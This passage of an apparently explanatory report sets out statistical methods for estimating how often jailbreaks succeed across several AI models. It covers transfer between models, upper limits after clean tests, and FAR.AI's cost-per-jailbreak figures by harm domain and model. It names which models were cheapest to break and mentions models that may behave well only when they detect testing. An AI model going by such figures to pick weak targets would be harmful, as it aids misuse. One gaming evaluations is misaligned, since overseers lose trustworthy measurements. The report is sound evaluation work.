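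If attacks that break a strong model usually break the weak ones too, the strong model adds little for someone who can already reach the weak ones. The ecosystem success probability is then close to its lower bound, the rate for the weakest model. The transfer rates of 44 to 81 percent may understate this pattern, because attacks do not work every time. When successful attacks were rerun on the same Claude or GPT model, at least 50 percent worked again, but the share was not always much higher. However, participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which would inflate the transfer rates.

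These reruns can't supply the covariance for an ecosystem estimate, because Dziemian and colleagues selected only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The share of attacks that work on at least one model is therefore close to 100 percent by construction. A matrix of attack results used to estimate overlap has to include the attacks that failed on every model.

*APort Vault* did keep the failed attacks. It took 2,809 attacks from a public contest, in which people tried to get a payment agent to send money to a forbidden recipient, and replayed them on 14 current models. Only 73 attacks succeeded on any model, and one succeeded on five. The paper fairly describes this as weak transfer, but the models' failures were still far from independent. Only 140 of 76,842 evaluations ended in a forbidden payment, and if models failed independently at that rate, an attack would almost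 never succeed on five of them. Half of the forbidden payments came from two of the 790 contest sessions. Most of the overlap came from differences between attacks, since nearly all of them failed on every model and a few worked on several.

#### Counting the wrong outcome

A loose definition of attack success inflates measured transfer between models more than it inflates measured success on a single model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to develop attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each set on the other three. Between 12 and 34 percent of the attacks drew harmful answers from the model they were developed on, but only 1.4 to 7.9 percent did so on another generation. An earlier version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. This overstated success on the original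 model by a factor of two to three and transfer by a factor of six to sixteen, because many attacks avoided a refusal on the new model without getting anything harmful.

One result from the payment contest could similarly be mistaken for a large shared weakness. At one level, 809 of 1,293 prompts got all 14 models to request a payment, but the payments went to an approved recipient, so no safeguard had failed.

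Mitra's low rates show that models from one family don't necessarily share weaknesses. The rates probably understate how often a working attack transfers, because they are percentages of all the attacks in a set, including those that failed on the original model. The search also tailored the attacks to one model, whereas Angell, Brinkmann and He used general strategies not tuned to any particular target. This may explain most of the difference between the studies. Attacks that are general, or that had to beat a strong model, seem to transfer well, unlike attacks fitted closely to one weak model.

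### Correlated mistakes outside red teaming

There is more data on ordinary mistakes than on safeguards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Its main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This doesn't quite fit a misuse estimate, because a person who wants harmful help cares whether a second model gives it, and usually not whether the two answers match.

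*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two questions. It defines joint failure, J, as the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is. If a red team reports the same quantity for successful attacks, anyone can work out the combined rate from it. The individual rates add up to the chance that at least one model helps plus the chance that both do, and the second of these is J times the first, so:

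P(A or B) = (p_A + p_B) / (1 + J)

In the example with a shared weak half, J is 8/32, or 0.25, and 0.40/1.25 gives 32 percent again.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They studied how 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers trained on each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier that share rose slightly even though the correlation fell. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so knowing that two models come from different developers is a poor substitute for measuring how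 often they fail together. It is uncertain whether safeguards behave like these judgements of fact.

### Estimating the overlap from an outcome matrix

To measure shared weakness, testers should run the same attacks on the same requests against every model, with the same judge and the same number of attempts. The attacks should include some developed on each model. If they were all developed on model A, the results will make A look more vulnerable than the others and will miss weaknesses that A doesn't have. Testers should also discount near-duplicate attacks, so that 50 rewordings of one idea don't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

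The simplest estimates come from counting. Suppose two models each get one attempt at 200 requests:

| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 16 | 24 |
| **A refuses** | 24 | 136 |

Each model helps with 20 percent of the requests, both help with 8 percent, and at least one helps with 32 percent. The covariance is 4 percentage points, the same as in the example with a shared weak half.

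A second run of model A provides a benchmark for the overlap between A and B. If attacks succeed in both runs on 8 percent of requests, the covariance between the runs is 4 points, the same as between A and B, so the two models have the same weak spots. If the covariance between A and B were 1 point instead, most of their weak spots would be different.

If the judge mistakes harmless answers to a particular request for harmful ones, it may do so for every model, and the matrix will show a shared weakness that doesn't exist. Having people check the requests on which nearly all models appear to fail can help catch these errors.

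#### Fitting a statistical model

Counting covers only the attacks, requests and attempts in the test. To predict what happens with more attempts or with new requests of the same kind, analysts can fit a model to the matrix. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the usual approach is to add up effects on the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which have no such limits:

log-odds of success = model effect + request effect + attack effect

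The model effect is higher for weaker models, the request effect for easier requests and the attack effect for stronger attacks. Analysts usually treat the request and attack effects as random draws from normal distributions and estimate the spread of each. A wide spread means that a lot of the difficulty is shared across models.

For example, suppose model A has an effect of −3 on the log-odds of helping and model B has an effect of −2. On an average request, their chances of helping are 4.7 and 11.9 percent under a weak attack with an effect of zero, and 26.9 and 50 percent under a strong attack that adds 2 to the log-odds. The chance that at least one model helps is 16.1 percent with the weak attack and 63.4 percent with the strong one. For an adversary equally likely to have either attack, it is 39.8 percent. Averaging each model's rates across the two attacks first and then assuming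 independence would give 41.9 percent.

If the adversary tries several attacks on one request, the product in the general formula runs over every attack on every model. The average usually has no exact formula, so analysts estimate it by simulation. They draw a request effect and a set of attack effects at random, calculate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, repeat this thousands of times and take the mean.

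The equation above ranks requests and attacks in the same order for every model, so it can't represent an attack that works well on model A and badly on model B. This makes the models look more alike than they are, which usually makes the combined estimate too low. Adding a separate effect for each pairing of model and attack, and of model and request, fixes the problem if the matrix has enough data to estimate how much these effects vary.

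*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how well a single ranking of models predicts jailbreak success. Using 2,622 prompts and 79 models, the study fitted a Rasch model, which has only model and prompt effects, to 50 models at a time and predicted the overall success rates of the other 29 from a few responses each. With five prompts per model, the average error was 12.5 percentage points. Combining the Rasch prediction with the observed success rate and a measure of how similarly the models respond to prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. A single scale therefore captures a good deal, but similarity between particular models adds information. The study scored responses with a crude judge that looked for refusal phrases, and it predicted individual models' success rates, not the chance that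 at least one model helps.

Analysts should test any fitted statistical model on how well it predicts the share of requests that at least one AI model will answer. They can leave out a fifth of the requests when fitting, predict the share for those requests, and compare it with the actual share. They should also repeat the test leaving out whole groups of attacks, because a statistical model that predicts new requests well may still fail on a new kind of attack. If the predictions are poor, the direct count of answered requests is the safer figure.

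#### When part of the matrix is missing

Testers may lack results because a provider closed their account, or because they stopped attacking a request after the first success. These gaps aren't random, so filling them in from the fitted model is risky. A safer method is to calculate the combined rate twice, first treating every missing result as a refusal and then as a success. Suppose a third model in the 200-request example has results for only 190 requests, all refusals. If neither A nor B answered the ten missing requests, the combined rate is between 32 and 37 percent. If A or B answered all ten, the gaps make no difference.

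Sometimes a model's only published figure comes from comparable but different requests. Analysts can still use the combined rate measured for the other models and apply the general bounds only when adding the new one. If A and B together have a measured rate of 32 percent and a separately tested model has a rate of 10 percent, the combined rate for all three is between 32 and 42 percent. From the three individual rates alone, the range would be 20 to 50 percent.

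## Allowing for small samples, zero results and untested models

A model that resists 300 attacks in a row may still have a weakness. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of working, 300 independent attacks would all fail about 5 percent of the time. Treating the attack success rate as zero could therefore understate the risk, especially from an adversary who can make hundreds of attempts. It is safer to estimate the highest plausible rate.

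### One model with no successes

The 95 percent upper limit is the success probability p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent attempts all fail, is 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate p is about 3/n. Any higher p would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. The limit is about 3 percent after 100 failed attempts, 1 percent after 300 and 0.1 percent after 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications in a whole series of operations.

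The limit isn't a best guess, since the true rate may be zero. It also assumes that the judge missed no successes.

### Several models with no successes

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that adding 3/n upper limits together makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent level. Suppose ten models each had no successful attacks in 300 trials, so each has an upper limit of 1 percent. Added together, the limits imply that an adversary who tries each model once could have a 10 percent chance of success. For the chance to be that high, all ten models would have to be at their limits, and the probability of seeing no successful attacks on any of them would then be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

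Reliability engineers have a better answer. Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov, in *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, credit it to Mirnyi and Solovyev (1964), who studied series systems whose parts had all passed their tests. The result can be explained by imagining the tested parts assembled into complete systems. For AI models, the first trial of each model forms one round, the second trial of each forms another, and so on. This gives 300 rounds, none of which contains a success. The rule for a single model then applies to the rounds, so the chance that a round contains at least one success is at most about 1 percent.

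If one of the ten models had only 100 trials, there would be 100 complete rounds, and the limit would be about 3 percent. Extra trials of the other nine would not lower it. If one model had no trials, there would be no complete rounds, and the limit would be 100 percent.

The algebra gives the same result. Let P be the chance of success on at least one model, with one attempt at each, and let n be the number of trials of the least-tested model. Model i passes all its nᵢ trials with probability (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ, which is at most (1 − pᵢ)^n. Multiplying over the models:

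P(every trial is clean) ≤ [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)]^n = (1 − P)^n

Setting the right side to 5 percent gives an upper limit for P of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In the worst case, all the risk lies in the least-tested model.

Whether the models share weaknesses makes little difference here. If testers put the same requests to every model, each request is a direct trial of the whole group, whatever weaknesses the models share. If they draw different requests for each model, the union bound gives almost the same limit, 3/n. The trials within each test still have to be independent.

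Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior belief about the rates, can also give misleading results here. If an analyst initially treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each model, 300 clean trials each leave an expected rate of 0.33 percent per model. Across ten independent models, that gives a 3.3 percent chance of at least one success, well above the upper limit of 1 percent. Although the prior looks neutral for a single model, it implies near-certainty that at least one of the ten is weak. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that both neutral priors and 95 percent limits can cause problems in further calculations, and recommend a prior that uses all the available information.

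### More than one attempt at each model

An adversary who makes k attempts at each model turns 300 trials into only 300/k rounds. The upper limit on the chance of at least one success becomes:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

Gnedenko and colleagues derive the same formula for a system with several copies of each part. If k varies between models, the limit depends on the model with the largest ratio of k to n.

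| Attempts at each model | Limit after 100 clean trials of each | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A clean test therefore provides little evidence about the risk from an adversary who makes as many attempts as the testers did. To keep the limit below 10 percent for an adversary who makes 1,000 attempts at each model, testers would need about 28,000 clean trials of every model.

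These limits treat every request as equally hard. If difficulty varies, the limits are too high for a goal picked at random, because repeated attempts at hard requests add little to the chance of success. For one particular goal, though, failed attempts at other goals may be weak evidence.

### Limits when some attacks succeed

Engineers have a more general method for tests with some failures, published by Buehler in 1957 and described in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980). The analyst ranks every possible set of test results from most to least reassuring. The upper limit is the highest risk that would produce results at least as reassuring as the observed ones 5 percent of the time. If there were no failures, this reduces to the formula for the least-tested model.

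Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example of a system with two parts, one of which passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. At 90 percent confidence, Buehler's method gives an upper limit of 32 percent on the system's chance of failure. Calculating a limit for each part and combining them, with an adjustment to keep the overall confidence at 90 percent, gives 58 percent. Li also warns that a computer search that stops too early can produce a limit that is too low.

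Buehler's calculation is difficult for systems with many parts, so engineers often use the Lindstrom–Madden approximation, which converts all the results into one test with as many trials as the smallest. For example, attacks might succeed in 3 of 300 trials on model A, 6 of 600 on model B, and none of 300 on each of eight other models.

1. Combine the observed rates with the independence formula: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 percent.
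2. Multiply by the smallest number of trials: 0.0199 × 300 is about 6 successes.
3. Find the ordinary 95 percent upper limit for 6 successes in 300 trials, which is 3.9 percent.

Adding ten separate limits would give about 12 percent. Harris and Soms proved that the approximation is conservative for several common ways of ranking the results. It assumes that the models are independent. If testers put the same requests to every model, it is simpler to count the requests on which at least one model helped and calculate the limit from that count.

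### Why the highest observed rate is usually too high

If ten models all have a true success rate of 5 percent and testers put 100 requests to each, the observed rates will still differ by chance. The highest of the ten will average about 8.6 percent and the lowest about 2 percent. An analyst who takes the highest rate as the lower bound on ecosystem risk will, on average, overstate that bound by more than three percentage points. With 1,000 requests per model, the highest rate would average about 6 percent.

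The bias comes from picking the top result. The independence formula uses all ten rates, so the errors above and below the true rates balance out on average if the models had separate tests.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on leaderboards of AI capability, where the top result belongs to the best model rather than the weakest. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.8 points by which new models typically took the lead in 2025.

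The simplest remedy is to retest the apparently weakest model on fresh requests and use only the new result. Xu and colleagues instead correct the score by repeatedly redrawing tasks at random from the original test. They measure how far the top model's score in each redraw exceeds its score on the full test, then scale the average excess to the size of the full test. To check this method, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method requires an outcome matrix because each redraw keeps all the models' results on a task together.

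#### Pulling noisy rates together

A hierarchical model assumes that the AI models' true rates come from a common distribution, and moves each observed rate towards the group average. In a simple version:

adjusted rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = V/(V + S)

V is the variance of the true rates between models, and S is the variance that chance adds to one model's observed rate. With 100 requests and an average rate of 5 percent, S is about 4.75 squared percentage points. Suppose one model's observed rate is 8 percent. If the true rates typically differ from the average by one point, V is 1 and the adjusted rate is 5.5 percent. If they typically differ by four points, V is 16 and the adjusted rate is 7.3 percent.

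*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applied such a model to three AI judges that had lost access to an answer key. The model reduced the estimate of the largest fall in a judge's agreement with the key from 16.7 points to 9.7 (95 percent interval −1.8 to 25.7), but barely changed the estimate of a small effect that had been measured precisely.

A hierarchical model moves each model's rate towards the group average. If one model really is much weaker than the rest, this understates the risk from the model that matters most for misuse. Grouping an open-weight model with nine well-defended hosted ones would therefore be a bad mistake. Retesting is better if testers have the resources, and a hierarchical model is more useful when the models are similar and each has had only a small test.

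### Untested models

An untested model can have any success rate from zero to 100 percent, so including it makes the upper limit for the whole group 100 percent. Sixty trials with no successes would bring the limit for that model down to about 5 percent, while 10,000 more trials of the other models would not lower it.

If a model can't be tested, an analyst can use results from similar models. Suppose testers failed to break any of nine similar models. With each model counted as one observation, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of such models that the same testing would break is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28 percent. Nine such results are therefore weak evidence about a tenth model, even if testers ran thousands of trials on each. The calculation also assumes that the untested model is like a random pick from the same group. If testers skipped it because its developer was small or uncooperative,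 the risk may be higher.

A hierarchical model can also produce a rate for an untested model, but that rate comes from the hierarchical model's assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards. Statistical priors can yield estimates for comparisons with little data, but they can't supply missing evidence when nothing in the data connects the groups. It is better to report the combined limit for the tested models and present the untested one as a separate scenario.

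### How much a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should move someone who is unsure whether a model is safe. The paper compares two possibilities: the model has an elevated rate of harmful answers, p, or an acceptable rate of half that. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the elevated rate divided by its chance under the acceptable rate:

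likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The table shows what a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, would mean at different rates.

| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean run at that rate | Clean run divides the odds by | Prompts needed to divide them by 10 |
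|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Kaur also calculates that 299 prompts are enough to give a model with a 1 percent rate less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. This is the 3/n rule solved for n. The standard is weaker than it may sound, because a model with a 0.5 percent rate would also have only a 22 percent chance of a clean run on the same prompts. A clean run therefore lowers the odds of a 1 percent rate relative to a 0.5 percent rate by a factor of only about 4.5.

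Telling two models apart takes even more data. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent.

#### The evidential ceiling

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence of safety.

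The boundary depends on the budget and on the choice to compare p with p/2. Even comparing p with an acceptable rate of zero would only halve the boundary. Testers can still report an upper limit below it, since 100,000 clean trials put the rate below about 3 in 100,000.

Such rare successes can matter if an adversary can automate attempts. At a success rate of 1.4 in 100,000, an adversary who made 10,000 independent attempts at each of ten models would have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

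#### Discrimination and attack success

Kaur extends the formula to skilled red teams by replacing the two rates with q₁, the chance that a testing campaign breaks a model with elevated risk, and q₀, the chance that it breaks one with acceptable risk. If n separate campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

With q₁ at 90 percent and q₀ at 10 percent, one failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. At a 0.1 percent rate, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. With q₀ at 85 percent, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by less than eight. If q₀ were also 90 percent, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. The value of a failed attack therefore depends on how well the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones, which can't be determined from its success rate alone.

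These figures are illustrative, not measured. Measuring q₁ requires a reference model with a known weakness, and q₀ is harder to estimate because testers need to know that a model is acceptably safe. The argument applies only to interpreting failed attacks. The attack success rate is still the right quantity for estimating what an adversary can achieve. An attack that breaks 90 percent of supposedly safe models would be poor at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones, but it would be very useful to an adversary and would cast doubt on whether those models are safe.

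### The independence assumption

All the limits above depend on the number of independent trials, which is often much smaller than the number of prompts. Benchmark writers may produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as roughly 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.6 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

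Repeated runs cause a similar problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyzes 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points. The 400 results were therefore about as informative as 47 independent ones.

Repeating the requests in a test is still useful for finding the ones a model rarely resists. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) sampled several answers to each request and found a 90 percent probability that the model it tested resisted at least one harmful request less than 2 percent of the time. A single run of the benchmark could easily miss such a weakness.

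For an adaptive attacker, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. An expert who fails after 100 prompts has completed one trial, not 100. If five independent experts each run a full campaign and fail, the upper limit on a campaign's success rate is still 45 percent. After a single failed campaign, it is 95 percent. Human red-teaming results with few participants can therefore look far more reassuring than they are.

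### Whether adaptive testing can do better

Kaur's boundary applies to ordinary independent trials, and Kaur acknowledges that adaptive testing might overcome it. Work on rare-event sampling suggests that adaptive methods can do so in some settings. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same kind of reweighting as Angell and colleagues to samples from a version of the model trained to produce the rare event more often. In the settings that were easiest to check, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead adapts a method from particle simulation to search a model's internal activity.

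These results weaken the claim that testing can't measure very rare failures. But the 800-fold gain came from models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters and from events the researchers had specified in advance. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

Kaur replies that adaptive testing may be less informative if a model recognizes that it is being tested. If the model then adopts a single strategy of behaving well, all the clean results reflect that strategy, and further tests add little. Kaur admits that this is not a proof, but better sampling can't solve the problem, because a precise estimate of behaviour during tests may still be a poor estimate of behaviour in use.

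### Attacks that nobody tried

Running more trials reduces sampling error but not the uncertainty about untested attacks. Kaur notes that clean results on one set of inputs place no limit on the failure rate for another set unless something links the two. In an extreme example, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests but complied when given one short text.

Suppose the ten models with 300 clean trials each have a combined limit of 1 percent for the attacks tested. An analyst also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the adversary has a different jailbreak that works on at least one of them. The upper figure becomes:

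0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9 percent

Running ten times as many trials of the same attacks would lower the estimate only to about 10.1 percent. Trying new kinds of attack would help more, as would better evidence for the 10 percent figure, such as how often new attack methods have broken models that passed earlier tests. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, so 10 percent would probably be too low for an adversary with similar skill and time.

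The table lists the direction in which each of these errors usually pushes an ecosystem estimate or its upper limit.

| Error | Direction | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering zero for a model with a clean test | Too low | An upper limit |
| Adding separate upper limits | Too high | The limit for the least-tested model |
| Taking the highest observed rate at face value | Too high | Fresh requests for that model |
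| Pulling a truly weak model towards the average | Too low | More trials of that model |
| Counting related prompts as independent | Limit too low | More varied prompts |
| Leaving out an untested model | Too low | Testing it, even briefly |
| Leaving out untried attacks | Too low | New attack methods |

These errors probably won't cancel out. In the examples above, picking the highest observed rate raises the estimate by a few percentage points and summing separate limits raises it by about nine, but one overlooked jailbreak could mean the true figure is near 100 percent rather than near zero.

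## Measuring how much effort each model costs an attacker

Every estimate so far is based on how often an adversary succeeds with a fixed amount of effort. Testers can instead fix what counts as success and measure the effort needed to reach it, in money, time or attempts.

Costs are easier to combine across models than attack success rates (ASRs). A combined ASR rises with each added model partly because the calculation ignores the cost of the extra attempts, whereas money spent attacking one model can't be spent on another. Suppose ten models each cost $1,000 on average to break, and every dollar spent on any of them has the same chance of success. The adversary then needs $1,000 on average to break one of them, however they divide the money.

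If the costs differ, an adversary who knows which model is cheapest to break pays only that model's cost. An adversary who doesn't know can split their spending evenly across all n models. One dollar in every n then goes to the cheapest model, so they pay at most n times its cost on average. If one model costs $100 to break and another costs $10,000, the average is between $100 and $200. The $200 limit holds however much the models' weaknesses overlap.

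### How FAR.AI tested four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures cost in dollars. To build its attacks, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. These combine in more than 100 million valid ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that their expert specified.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests are technically specific but don't mention a purpose, and half are plainly harmful. Two outside specialists reviewed each of the technical ones. When the researchers asked the four models to classify the requests, the models labelled every request harmful or refused to engage with it, with one exception. The successful attacks therefore worked because safeguards failed, not because the models considered the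 requests harmless.

Running every attack on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million conversations. The researchers used three stages instead, so that weak attacks dropped out early:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack advanced through the stages separately for each model and domain. If it passed the last stage, it counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. The first stage tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than the high setting used for the other two models.

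#### The judge's errors

Compared with people's labels on 600 responses, the judge wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of real successes. Both error rates may be slightly too low, because people rechecked only the responses where their labels differed from the judge's.

Because the judge misses that many successes, the 75 percent threshold is much stricter than it looks. If the overall error rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach a measured ASR of 75 percent. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes and had no false positives in a small sample. At those rates, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 percent and fail the test.

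The judge probably misses fewer of the answers that strong attacks produce, since ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology on Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11 percent of successes.

#### Results by domain

This table gives the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak by random search. Where the cost is "over $14,200", the search found none:

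| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

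Grok 4.5 took the least effort to break in four domains, but none of the four models broke in biology. Which model is weakest therefore depends on the attacker's goal, and an analyst who uses Grok 4.5's effort figure for the chemical domain as its figure for biology could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

The companies seem to block biology requests more heavily than others. When the researchers sent the requests without any jailbreak, Gemini's provider blocked 97 to 100 percent of those in biology before the model generated anything, but at most 3 percent in any other domain. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 81 to 83 percent in biology and at most 39 percent elsewhere. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gives two reasons in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary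 commitments focused on it, and the line between harmless and harmful requests is clearer there than in chemistry.

The expert's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed on the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random search may therefore be a good way to find a model's weakest domains, even if an expert would need a very different amount of effort to break them.

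The tests took place in late June and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both since released newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The effort measured in these tests is therefore not a reliable estimate for newer models, even from the same developer.

### Two ways to calculate the cost

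FAR.AI has published two different costs for cyber on Grok 4.5, $24 and $206. They come from the same testing but measure different things.

The $24 figure is an average cost per jailbreak, meaning the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The overall averages of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro use the same calculation. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini, which implies total costs of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. An overall average can be higher than the average for a single domain because it counts each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several domains.

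*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that works in every domain. A jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and Gleave says in the interview that the broadest ones worked in four.

The $206 figure is a first-success cost, the expected spending of an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak they can confirm. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by average cost per jailbreak, but the most expensive of the four jailbroken domains by first-success cost. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, or if many barely passed the 75 percent threshold, since the first-success cost gives less weight to both.

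By the conversion explained below, an attacker with $100 would have a 98 percent chance of success if the cost were $24 and a 38 percent chance if it were $206. The first-success cost suits a misuse estimate better, because most attackers need one jailbreak rather than dozens.

#### The first-success formula

The formula describes an attacker who tries candidate attacks in random order. They screen each candidate on a few requests, drop it if it does badly, and otherwise test it on many more. In slightly simplified notation:

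cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V/W) × R

**The price of one attempt, c,** is the average number of tokens (pieces of text) used, multiplied by the provider's price.

The term in square brackets is the number of attempts made on each candidate. Every candidate gets K₁ = 8 screening attempts. A share s of candidates succeed on at least half of these and go on to a total of K₂ = 103 attempts. That total comes from a standard calculation of how many attempts it takes to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85 percent of requests from one that works on 75 percent.

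The number of candidates tried before a success is V/W, where V is the number of candidates in the test and W is the expected number that would pass both the screening and the longer test. W is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both. Before this calculation, Timm and colleagues discount candidates with middling success rates. They give no weight to candidates with a measured ASR of 50 percent or less and treat those above 90 percent as fully reliable.

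**The correction for near-duplicates, R,** is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike. The similarity of two candidates is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any blocks that every candidate contains. If there are m equally successful candidates and each pair has a similarity of ρ, then:

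R = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

This has the same form as the earlier correction for related prompts. If ten attacks are identical, R is 10, which cancels the apparent benefit of finding ten.

For example, suppose an attempt costs one cent and 10 percent of candidates pass the screening. Each candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, which cost 17.5 cents. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are universal, the attacker tries about 50 before finding one, which costs $8.75. If the 20 universal candidates have a similarity of 0.2 to each other, R is 4.8 and the cost rises to $42.

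The near-duplicate correction is debatable for this attacker, whose effort depends on the share of candidates that work. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random needs about 50 tries to find one, whether or not the 20 are alike. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for uncertainty, because if all 20 are versions of one idea, a new set of 1,000 candidates might not include that idea. Leaving the correction out would give lower estimates of effort, and an analyst could report both versions as a range.

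Screening affects the cost estimates more than any other setting. An attacker who skipped it and ran the full 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $719 instead of $102 for chemical requests on Grok 4.5, and about $6,200 instead of $581 for cyber requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Timm and colleagues varied the number of screening attempts from 1 to 30, the median cost across domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. The ranking of the models never changed, so it is much more certain than the dollar amounts.

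#### What "over $14,200" means

When no candidate is universal, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite estimate of effort. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3 in these cases, following the 3/n rule for tests with no successes.

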